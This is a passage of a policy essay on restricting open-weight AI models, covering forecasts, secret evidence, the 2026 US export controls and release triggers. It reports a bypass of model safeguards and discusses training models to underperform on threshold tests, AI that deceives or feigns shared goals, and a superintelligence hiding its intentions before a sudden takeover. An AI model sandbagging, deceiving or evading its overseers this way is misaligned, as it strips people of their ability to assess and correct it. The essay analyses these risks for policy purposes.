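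A forecast with a wide spread can still support a decision if the decision is the same across the spread. Suppose that a major outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and take three estimates of its yearly probability from the later survey: 0.005 per cent, 0.3 per cent and 1 per cent. The expected yearly loss is then $50 million, $3 billion or $10 billion. The costs and effects of the two measures below are invented:

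| Measure | Yearly cost | Saving at 0.005% | Saving at 0.3% | Saving at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and preparation that cut the risk by a fifth | $5 million | $10 million | $600 million | $2 billion |
| A ban on open frontier models that halves the risk | $2 billion | $25 million | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |

The tests and preparation are worth their cost under all three estimates, so a government could adopt them without deciding which experts to believe. The ban is worth its cost only under the highest estimate. Even that result assumes the ban would halve the risk, which is generous because the forecast also covers laboratory accidents and closed models.

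Forecasts can also help a government decide which test results should worry it. The later panel's median forecast would have risen from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the laboratory trial had found a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the beginners had succeeded. Even if all these figures are several times too high, their order may be right, and that order is a better basis for a threshold than a number an official picked alone. Officials should choose the panel and the method of combining its answers beforehand, because either choice can change whether the result crosses the threshold. They would still have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

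A ban needs more support than this. If those who want a ban bear the burden of persuasion, the later survey's median of 0.3 per cent won't meet it, because even the middle half of the answers span a factor of 200. The exception is a ban that would be worthwhile even on the low estimates. Otherwise, they would need evidence about the particular model, such as a trial in which it clearly helped beginners, and some reason to think that a ban would keep the ability from attackers. Forecasts are also not enough for someone who wants to release a model and has to show that the risk is low. The superforecasters' median of 0.01 per cent doesn't prove safety, because forecasters of this kind have been among the slowest to see what AI would soon be able to do.

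## Evidence that cannot be published

A government that wants to ban a particular model needs evidence about that model, and officials may claim to have some that they can't show anyone. They may be telling the truth, but an official with a weak case could make the same claim.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Governments classify evidence mainly to protect how they got it. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts messages in which criminals discuss using the next version of an open model to attack water companies. The messages would be good evidence of who would misuse the model, but if the agency published them, the criminals would change how they communicate.

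Other evidence is dangerous to publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. The danger may lie in details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea, such as using a chain reaction to make a bomb. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which pointing to information that is already public can help an attacker who did not know which of the many available facts mattered.

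Attention hazards are particularly hard to manage with open weights. If testers find that a closed model is unusually good at one kind of attack, its developer can restrict the model before they publish the finding. Attackers can learn from a warning about an open-weight model which one to download, even if the warning is meant for defenders.

Companies keep evidence secret for commercial reasons too. Test results can reveal how a developer trained its model or who its customers are. METR, for example, reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement.

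| Reason for secrecy | Typical evidence | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Intercepted messages about a planned attack | The source no longer needs protection |
| Information hazard | The steps by which a model helped testers with a weapon | Defences have improved, or the steps are widely known |
| Commercial confidentiality | Training methods and customer lists | Competitors have caught up |

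One test report may contain all of these, and officials can withhold the whole report when only a few pages need protection.

### What a secret claim is worth

The evidence that best distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one is often the hardest to publish. A transcript of a model solving a hard step in making a pathogen would be much more informative about real attacks than a benchmark score, but unlike the score, it would be unsafe to publish. If officials could use only public evidence, they would sometimes have to allow a release that they had good reason to stop.

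But secrecy can also hide a weak case. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. Decades later a victim's daughter obtained a copy, which described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

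Officials' claim to have secret evidence that a model is dangerous should persuade people less the more often officials would make the same claim about harmless models. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and officials would claim to have secret evidence against 90 per cent of dangerous models. If they would also claim to have it against 30 per cent of harmless ones, the claim raises the probability of danger only to about 14 per cent (0.045 / 0.33). If they would claim to have it against just 3 per cent of harmless ones, it rises to about 61 per cent.

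Outsiders can estimate how often officials' claims are false only by checking some past claims against the evidence. If that evidence stays secret forever, honest officials cannot earn a reputation for accuracy.

### The June 2026 export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to restrict two models it had released three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

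The administration cited national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile users could get past the models' safeguards.

Anthropic disputed both the severity of the problem and the process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It had watched a demonstration of the bypass, which found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release one. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set by law that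 was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had made commitments about future releases, but he did not explain them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

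Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence more fully. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

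This was a test of marginal risk, and it suggests that what the Amazon researchers demonstrated added almost nothing to what people could already do. It doesn't rule out that someone could have used the same method to get something worse. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at the government's CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, the known evidence was a poor reason to withdraw the models from everyone.

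Nearly all of these technical details come from Anthropic, which had a product to sell. Lutnick's public explanation was that two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That leaves the public unable to tell whether Anthropic fixed a real danger, officials corrected a mistake, or the two sides struck a bargain that gave the government earlier access to Anthropic's next models.

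### What carries over to open weights

Anthropic could switch these models off after release, which no developer can do with published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on open models can still work, but only at the right points. One such point is before publication, when outsiders haven't been able to test the model and so are least able to judge whether the government is right.

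Secret evidence against an open model would more likely concern what the model can do without safeguards, or who plans to use it, than a way to bypass the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can block a bypass, and there is then little reason to keep the details secret. Nobody can fix every copy of an open model, so a dangerous way of using one might have to stay secret for years.

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can more easily check a government's claims about it. Several organisations published their own tests of GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release. If a government had used secret evidence to block that release, those organisations would have needed the developer's help to test the model.

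The procedural problem is the same for open-weight and closed models. An official can send a developer a letter that takes effect at once, carries criminal penalties and gives no details. A small laboratory or university that publishes weights would probably find it harder than Anthropic did to negotiate its way out in 18 days.

### A review programme with unpublished rules

Ten days before the June controls, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability, and also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which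 models meet it, according to Fortune (2026). Just Security notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

A White House official said the administration's AI framework was finished on time (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration had decided to share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

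Outsiders' knowledge of how the White House guidelines treat open models also comes from unnamed sources. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported on 4 August that the government expected only closed American models with leading hacking abilities to undergo testing. Open models from American companies would be exempt. MacCarthy thinks Chinese open models are exempt as well, and attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association.

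The exemption is odd because nobody can recall published weights, but there may be a sound reason for it. Officials may think American open models are too far behind the best closed models to need a review, or they may fear losing the market to Chinese developers. They may also have yielded to lobbying. Outsiders cannot judge whether the exemption is justified without seeing the framework.

It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar) that skipping it would be risky, and the Center for American Progress argues that the June controls turned it into licensing in practice. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that nobody outside knows whether the review stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's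 AISI, which tests many American models.

On 9 September, groups as different as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

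The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records run to 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model early. Officials cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of legal advice and internal discussions, among other grounds. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

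Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because developers who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. But attackers would probably gain little from knowing which kinds of model the review covers or what happens to a model that fails. A published threshold might tempt developers to stop just below it, but officials could reserve the power to cover models below it, as the European Union does.

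### The hydrogen bomb article

Governments had to deal with unpublishable evidence long before AI. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out. The government submitted secret statements to the court. The magazine's lawyers could read them after getting security clearances, but could not discuss them with the editors.

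Judge Robert Warren doubted that anybody could build a bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. In AI policy, this would be called a claim about uplift. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He blocked the article, a rare exception to the rule against prior restraint.

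The case ended within six months. A researcher found reports on bomb design on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by an amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

Warren's injunction depended as much on whether the information was available elsewhere as on how bad the harm could be. Outsiders can investigate availability without seeing any secrets. A government that blocks an open model could therefore keep its account of an attack secret but publish the list of existing models it compared with the new one. Anthropic's best argument in June was a comparison of this kind.

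### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December a board of outside experts advising the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

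The board could not justify withholding those details by publishing them, but it did publish its reasoning, which allowed scientists to dispute it. Many did, arguing that health officials might need to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. The government wanted to give the full papers to people with a good reason to read them, but nobody found a workable way to do it.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and new information, changed its mind, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

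Delay worked fairly well in this case, because the board learned something before the journals took the irreversible step of publishing. The reversal also shows how uncertain the expert judgment was. The board reported a vote of 12 to 6, which told the public how much its members disagreed without revealing anything dangerous. A panel that reviews an AI model could do the same. Before its first difficult case, it would also need to set up a secure way to share the details with other experts.

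### The TikTok case

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Members had received classified briefings. When TikTok sued, the Justice Department gave the judges secret evidence that the company's lawyers could not see.

An appeals court upheld the law that December, and the Supreme Court did so in January 2025, both relying on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the decision not to consider the secret material and wrote that such evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns".

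The government's public case against TikTok was largely about what might happen. TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans, and Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand it over. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The courts still deferred to the government's judgment that the danger was serious enough to act on.

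The ruling gives people who favor restrictions some reason to believe that a well-supported public argument about future harm can succeed without secret evidence. However, the judges were reviewing a law that large majorities in Congress had passed, not a letter from one department. They also didn't have to decide what to do when the public evidence is too weak but the secret evidence might be strong enough, which is the harder problem for open weights.

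### Can the procedure be public instead?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they can't examine, but that some policies citizens would support fail if officials reveal them. The objection to secret evidence is strongest when a government uses it to force people to do something, because they can't dispute it as they could a published forecast.

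Thompson argues that officials may keep some things secret if the decision to do so is itself open to public debate. For example, a police force can admit that it uses unmarked cars without publishing their number plates. Similarly, a government could keep its evidence about an AI model secret but publish what kinds of evidence justify a restriction, who checks the evidence, how a developer can appeal and when the restriction ends.

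This is a good reply to people who reject all secret evidence, but it doesn't help the American review programme, whose procedure is also secret. Even a public procedure can be a formality. If reviewers have approved all hundred of a government's requests, the requests may all have been justified, or the reviewers may never have really tested them. Citizens would need to know how often reviewers refuse requests, and some of the old evidence would eventually have to be published.

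### Ways to check secret evidence

The simplest remedy is to let independent people with security clearances read the evidence. Britain has long had an independent reviewer of its terrorism laws, who sees secret material and publishes reports. A reviewer for AI would need enough technical help to repeat the government's tests and compare the model with existing ones. But reviewers may see only what an agency chooses to show them. Few people have both the clearance and the skill, and many of them have worked for the agencies or companies involved.

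A security-vetted advocate has a stronger reason to find faults in secret evidence, because the advocate argues for the party who isn't allowed to see it. Some British immigration and terrorism cases use these "special advocates". The main drawback is that once advocates have read the evidence, they usually need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained terrorism suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

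The advocate in a dispute about a model would need engineers as well as lawyers. Anthropic, for example, answered the Amazon report by running experiments. Users might also need their own advocate, because a developer may accept an unjustified restriction to stay on good terms with the government, even if hospitals and small companies lose a model they need.

Governments can also publish a summary of the secret evidence. In August 2026 several senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to AI models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A useful summary would state the alleged harm, its probability and how confident the analysts are. Probability and confidence are different, since an analyst might put the probability at 60 per cent but have low confidence in that figure because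 it rests on one informant. Officials can also leave out doubts, as the CIA did before the Iraq war when it published a paper on Iraq's weapons without many of the caveats and dissents in the classified version. Somebody who has read the secret evidence should therefore certify that the summary is fair.

Delayed disclosure lets outsiders check the evidence later. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give its maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Officials could treat a method of bypassing a closed model's safeguards the same way. A method for making a pathogen with an open model may never be safe to publish, but officials could still release the reviewers' votes, the comparison with other models and an account of whether the prediction came true.

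An expiry date puts pressure on the government to use these remedies. Suppose any restriction based on unpublished evidence ends after 90 days unless officials publish enough to justify it or convince a reviewer who has heard from an opposing advocate. In the earlier examples, a three-month delay required a 10 per cent probability of danger and a ban required 40 per cent. An unchecked claim from officials who often raise false alarms gave a probability of only 14 per cent, enough for the delay but not the ban. If an effective review cut the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent without rejecting more true alarms, the probability would be 61 per cent, and the same secret evidence could support a ban.

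## Rules that restrict when set evidence appears

A trigger is a finding, agreed in advance, that starts a stated restriction once it is made. An expiry date is also set in advance, but it ends a restriction.

A complete trigger has five parts. In a flood plan, for example, the indicator is the height of the river, the threshold is five metres, and the response is to evacuate the town. The other two parts are someone who reads the gauge and someone who must order the evacuation. If nobody has to give that order, the plan has no trigger, because the river can pass five metres without an evacuation.

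Rules with such triggers appeal to people who disagree about whether or when open models will become dangerous, because they can still agree on what to do if it happens. Those who think the danger is imminent expect the restriction to start soon, while those who think it will never come expect the rule to require only some testing.

### If-then commitments

A developer making an if-then commitment promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

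Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could advise a beginner on making a chemical or biological weapon. The beginner has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Its developer could then offer the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them.

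An open-weight release can't meet either condition, so the commitment would forbid it. But Karnofsky thinks some risks might justify better security for closed models without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits, and he doesn't settle which commitments make sense for open weights. If-then commitments have also attracted people who want evidence before regulation. Transformer noted that a group calling for evidence-based policy had proposed a similar "blueprint" that matched possible findings to possible responses.

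Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The promises have become weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic removed language implying it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times.

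Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for changing its policy that matter for any trigger. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund came to prefer this candour to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions.

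The February version also dropped, without explanation, all mention of hacking, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, which shows that a list of triggers may omit the first danger to appear.

### The NTIA scheme

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, designed a system of triggers for open models and published it on 30 July 2024, in the report for which CDT had sent comments (NTIA, 2024). In the report's *Conclusion*, NTIA said there was too little evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency also argued that a ban then would make this evidence harder to gather.

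NTIA's *Recommendations* would have the government collect evidence about the risks and benefits of open models, compare it with thresholds, and act if the results warrant it. For each risk, officials would keep at least one leading indicator, which is a measurement that gives warning before the risk is present. They would also keep a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted access to weights.

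The capabilities of closed models are one leading indicator of what open models will be able to do. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open ones, and restrictions work best if they are imposed before that time ends.

NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates the scheme with models that help people make a weapon. The two indicators are how much training a person still needs, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy. If a model enables someone with a master's degree to make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the *Appendix* suggests that the government consider restricting either the models or the materials. It suggests doing nothing about the same model if the law already controls the materials tightly.

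This is a sensible way to take existing defences into account, but the responsible agency "may or may not" recommend the listed response. It could see the indicator pass the threshold and then start a new argument about whether the evidence was significant enough.

### Has anybody carried it out?

American officials have built parts of the scheme, but no agency has publicly put all of it into practice. CAISI measures how far open models trail the frontier. In April 2026 it tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind in general ability. There is no public rule for what should happen if that gap falls to four months.

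The closest match to such a rule is the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026, which includes a classified test of hacking ability. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a high score leads to only a weak response, because developers may choose whether to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with trusted partners.

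The review also seems to exclude the open models that NTIA was writing about. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that these models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply. That would be a trigger for open weights, but officials have not said publicly how large an increase it would require.

### A trigger for hacking

Suppose Congress wants developers to withhold open models that can hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview until defenders are ready. The open model's own test score, the obvious indicator, would usually arrive too late. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after its weights were public.

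The trigger therefore has to depend on closed models, whose abilities open models can be expected to reach in about 4 to 7 months, by AISI's estimate. The time is counted from the release of a closed model with the dangerous ability. A month is a fair allowance for testing, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains figures from 34 days after that model's release. If nobody has chosen a threshold, two more months is realistic, since the White House took about that long to finish its framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The other times in the table are assumptions, and three months would be quick for an ordinary federal rule.

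| Step | Time needed | Left of a 4-month runway | Left of a 7-month runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the closed model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Decide whether it crossed the threshold | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| Write and issue a rule | 3 months | Nothing; the rule is 1 month late | 2 months |
| Choose a threshold, if nobody has done so | 2 months | Nothing; the rule is 3 months late | Nothing |

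Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and around 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it. A five-month process that began on the day of Anthropic's announcement would have produced a rule on 7 September, about ten days after the weights were out. In 2025, when AISI put the gap between such releases at 6 to 10 months, the same process would have finished with at least a month to spare.

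Congress could save most of the time by writing the rule before the evidence appears. Once any closed model broke into an agreed simulated network in at least half of its attempts, the rule might require developers to hold back open models of similar ability for 90 days and test versions without safeguards. CAISI would test the closed model, and the Commerce Secretary would have two weeks to announce the result. Testing and announcement would then take about six weeks, leaving between two and a half and five and a half months. Testing the closed model before its release would add another month.

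A lower threshold would also allow more time to respond. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when a model comes near the tripwire. If 80 is the dangerous score and closed models gain five points a month, a threshold of 70 starts the response two months sooner. But it also applies to models that stop at 75 and never become dangerous.

### Test scores, trials, incidents and forecasts

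A trigger can depend on a model's capability, its uplift, actual incidents or expert forecasts. Triggers that take effect earlier usually provide weaker evidence of real harm.

| What sets it off | How early it fires | How often it fires falsely | Why it might not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a test score | Before release, and months ahead if it depends on closed models | Often, because a high score may not help anyone in practice | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability |
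| Uplift: a trial with people | Before release only if the developer waits for the trial | Less often | The trial is too small |
| Incident: an attack that used a model | After release and after the harm | Rarely wrong about the harm, but often unsure of the cause | Nobody identifies the model |
| Forecast: an expert panel's estimate | Possibly years ahead | Unknown, because nobody can check it in time | The experts underestimate progress |

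AI models have started to set off capability triggers in biology, but the level of risk is still unclear. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, however, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question.

Karnofsky suggests a cheaper way to learn where the danger lies. Researchers could let beginners consult a human expert by chat, as a stand-in for a future model, and see how much further the beginners get with harmless versions of the tasks. The transcripts would show which questions matter most, and researchers could turn those into quick tests for real models. If even the expert's advice made little difference, that would be a reason to doubt the whole account of the risk.

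Governments could use a quick test to decide which models need a trial. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the quick test flags 90 of them along with 360 harmless ones, four in five alarms are false. A trial of the flagged models with 60 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would then classify 54 of the dangerous models and 18 of the harmless ones as dangerous. This reduces the share of false alarms to a quarter but raises the number of missed dangerous models from 10 to 46. Such a system works better if the quick test is enough to justify a short delay and the trial decides on anything longer, so that the standard of proof rises with the severity of the measure.

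Rules triggered by incidents suit fraud better than pandemics. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments fit a few large, preventable catastrophes, and that harms which build up through many small incidents may be easier to handle by reacting as they appear. Even forecasts, which should give the earliest warning, can be late. Most experts in the 2025 biorisk study predicted that AI would match the best virologists years later than it did.

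### Waiting for the first small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 for waiting until an incident occurs before restricting open-weight models. He thinks people hate preparing for a disaster and overreact once one has started, and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in. He concludes that campaigning for early action uses up a great deal of goodwill, so people should do it only when the first small disaster would come too late to serve as a warning.

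He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI. Such a system would hide its intentions until it could win with one sudden strike, and learning to control it could take years of research. But he doesn't see this as a strong reason to ban open weights now. Closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and if their developers had learned to make them safe, those closed models could help people prepare for dangerous open models.

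He thinks hacking is different because the government would ban open models long before criminals made the internet unusable. He applies the same argument to bioterrorism, since most attacks so far have killed nobody and AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that once somebody killed two people with an AI-assisted anthrax mailing, the government would panic and ban everything.

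Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between the doubling of capability and the thousandfold increase. But he argues that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

At the historical rate of 36 biological attacks in about fifty years, or 0.72 a year, the chance of no attack during a small stage of six months is about 70 per cent (e^−0.36). If AI makes attacks five times as frequent, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. But an attack is a warning about AI only if investigators find out that AI was involved. If they find out a third of the time, the chance of no warning is about 55 per cent even at the higher rate. Alexander's argument is therefore much weaker for biology than for hacking, where attacks happen every day.

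A ban after the first disaster also can't recall the model that caused it, or any released in the meantime. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June, and GLM-5.3 overtook both in August. If an attack using GLM-5.2 had gone undetected for six months, all three models would have been public before anyone reacted.

Governments also may not react as Alexander expects. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had not passed any of the three main AI bills. Alexander could reply that the break-in did too little damage, but for hacking he predicts only "some number of billions of dollars in damage" before a ban, and nobody has agreed to that as a threshold. Supporters of release also have a reason to dislike his plan, since a ban that politicians write in a panic would probably cover far more models than a trigger negotiated beforehand.

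### Who has to prove that the threshold was crossed?

Under a rule that restricts a model when set evidence appears, people argue about whether the model crossed the threshold instead of whether it is too dangerous. That question is narrower and usually easier to test, but one side still has the burden of proof and loses if the answer is unclear.

Suppose the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate at breaking into a simulated network, and a model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts. Its measured rate is 45 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 68 per cent. Because that interval includes 50 per cent, whichever party has the burden of proof fails to meet it, whether the government must show that the model is above the threshold or the developer must show that it is below.

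More attempts would narrow the interval, and for hacking they are fairly cheap. AISI puts the cost of a long attempt on one of its simulated networks at about $85 for a leading closed model. At that price, 400 attempts would cost $34,000. If the model still succeeded 45 per cent of the time, the top of the interval would be just below 50 per cent. More attempts can't show whether the simulated network resembles a real one, or whether a skilled attacker would get more out of the model.

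When Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, it accepted the burden of proof and added the safeguards anyway. But it found that the same uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies to act. NTIA's scheme puts the burden on the government, which would need to show that the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits.

It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director has the authority to set the threshold and to decide which models have crossed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the agencies make the final decision. That would help with technical errors, but the threshold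 would still be secret, so the public couldn't check it.

### Gaming and moving thresholds

Developers benefit if their models appear to stay below the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic acknowledged that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could have required expensive safeguards or a pause. An open-weight developer could run weak tests on its model, or train it to do badly on the test the rule uses. Supporters of restriction could cheat too, by proposing a test that is bound to put every new model over the threshold.

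It may be hard to tell whether a developer is gaming a threshold or being cautious. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's hacking score from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent and would have brought it under a threshold of 85. That is a good result if the ability is gone, but not if an attacker can restore it with a little retraining. The tester should therefore retrain the model before measuring it, and keep some of the test questions secret.

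People also move thresholds as models reach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause development if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. AI models have since done these things or come close, and companies have not paused. The essay proposes that companies honour the commitments they would have made in 2020. That would keep the thresholds fixed, but it assumes that people would have chosen them well, and some early alarms, such as the one over GPT-2, now look exaggerated.

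Other thresholds become outdated because the indicator they use is a poor proxy for ability. A 2023 executive order defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. NTIA points out that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 soon beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. A government needs a way to correct such mistakes. It could allow changes to the threshold at fixed dates, with published reasons, and forbid them while a model near the threshold is awaiting a decision.

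### Release abroad

An American rule that restricts models when set evidence appears may work as designed and still fail to keep a capability out of circulation. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that the risks will persist if other countries that can build such models do not restrict them too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Lawfare describes the release as the market's reply. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the restrictions did not cause its development, but they made its promise of access without borders more attractive.

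The response to a trigger should therefore include measures that work no matter who publishes the weights. If a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders can expect an open model to match it within months, perhaps from a Chinese developer. The same finding that delays American open releases could also trigger a deadline for agencies to repair their systems and early access to the closed model for hospitals and water companies. The June executive order already sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, but it doesn't tie either measure to a threshold.

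### Triggers that lift a restriction

A trigger can also end a restriction, and the case for doing so is strongest after a foreign release. If an American developer has to withhold a model and an equally capable open model then appears abroad, the restriction still deprives users of the withheld model's benefits but prevents much less harm.

The rule would need to say how close two models must be to count as equal. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, but the margin of error left room for a real difference. A developer who wanted to publish a model like Mythos Preview would call the two equal. On this evidence, the side with the burden of proof would lose, whether that was a government that had to show a difference or a developer that had to show any difference was small.

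Company policies have for years included conditions under which their rules can be loosened. Anthropic's original escape clause covered only an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that using the clause would have given Anthropic reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot. The 2026 policy instead starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

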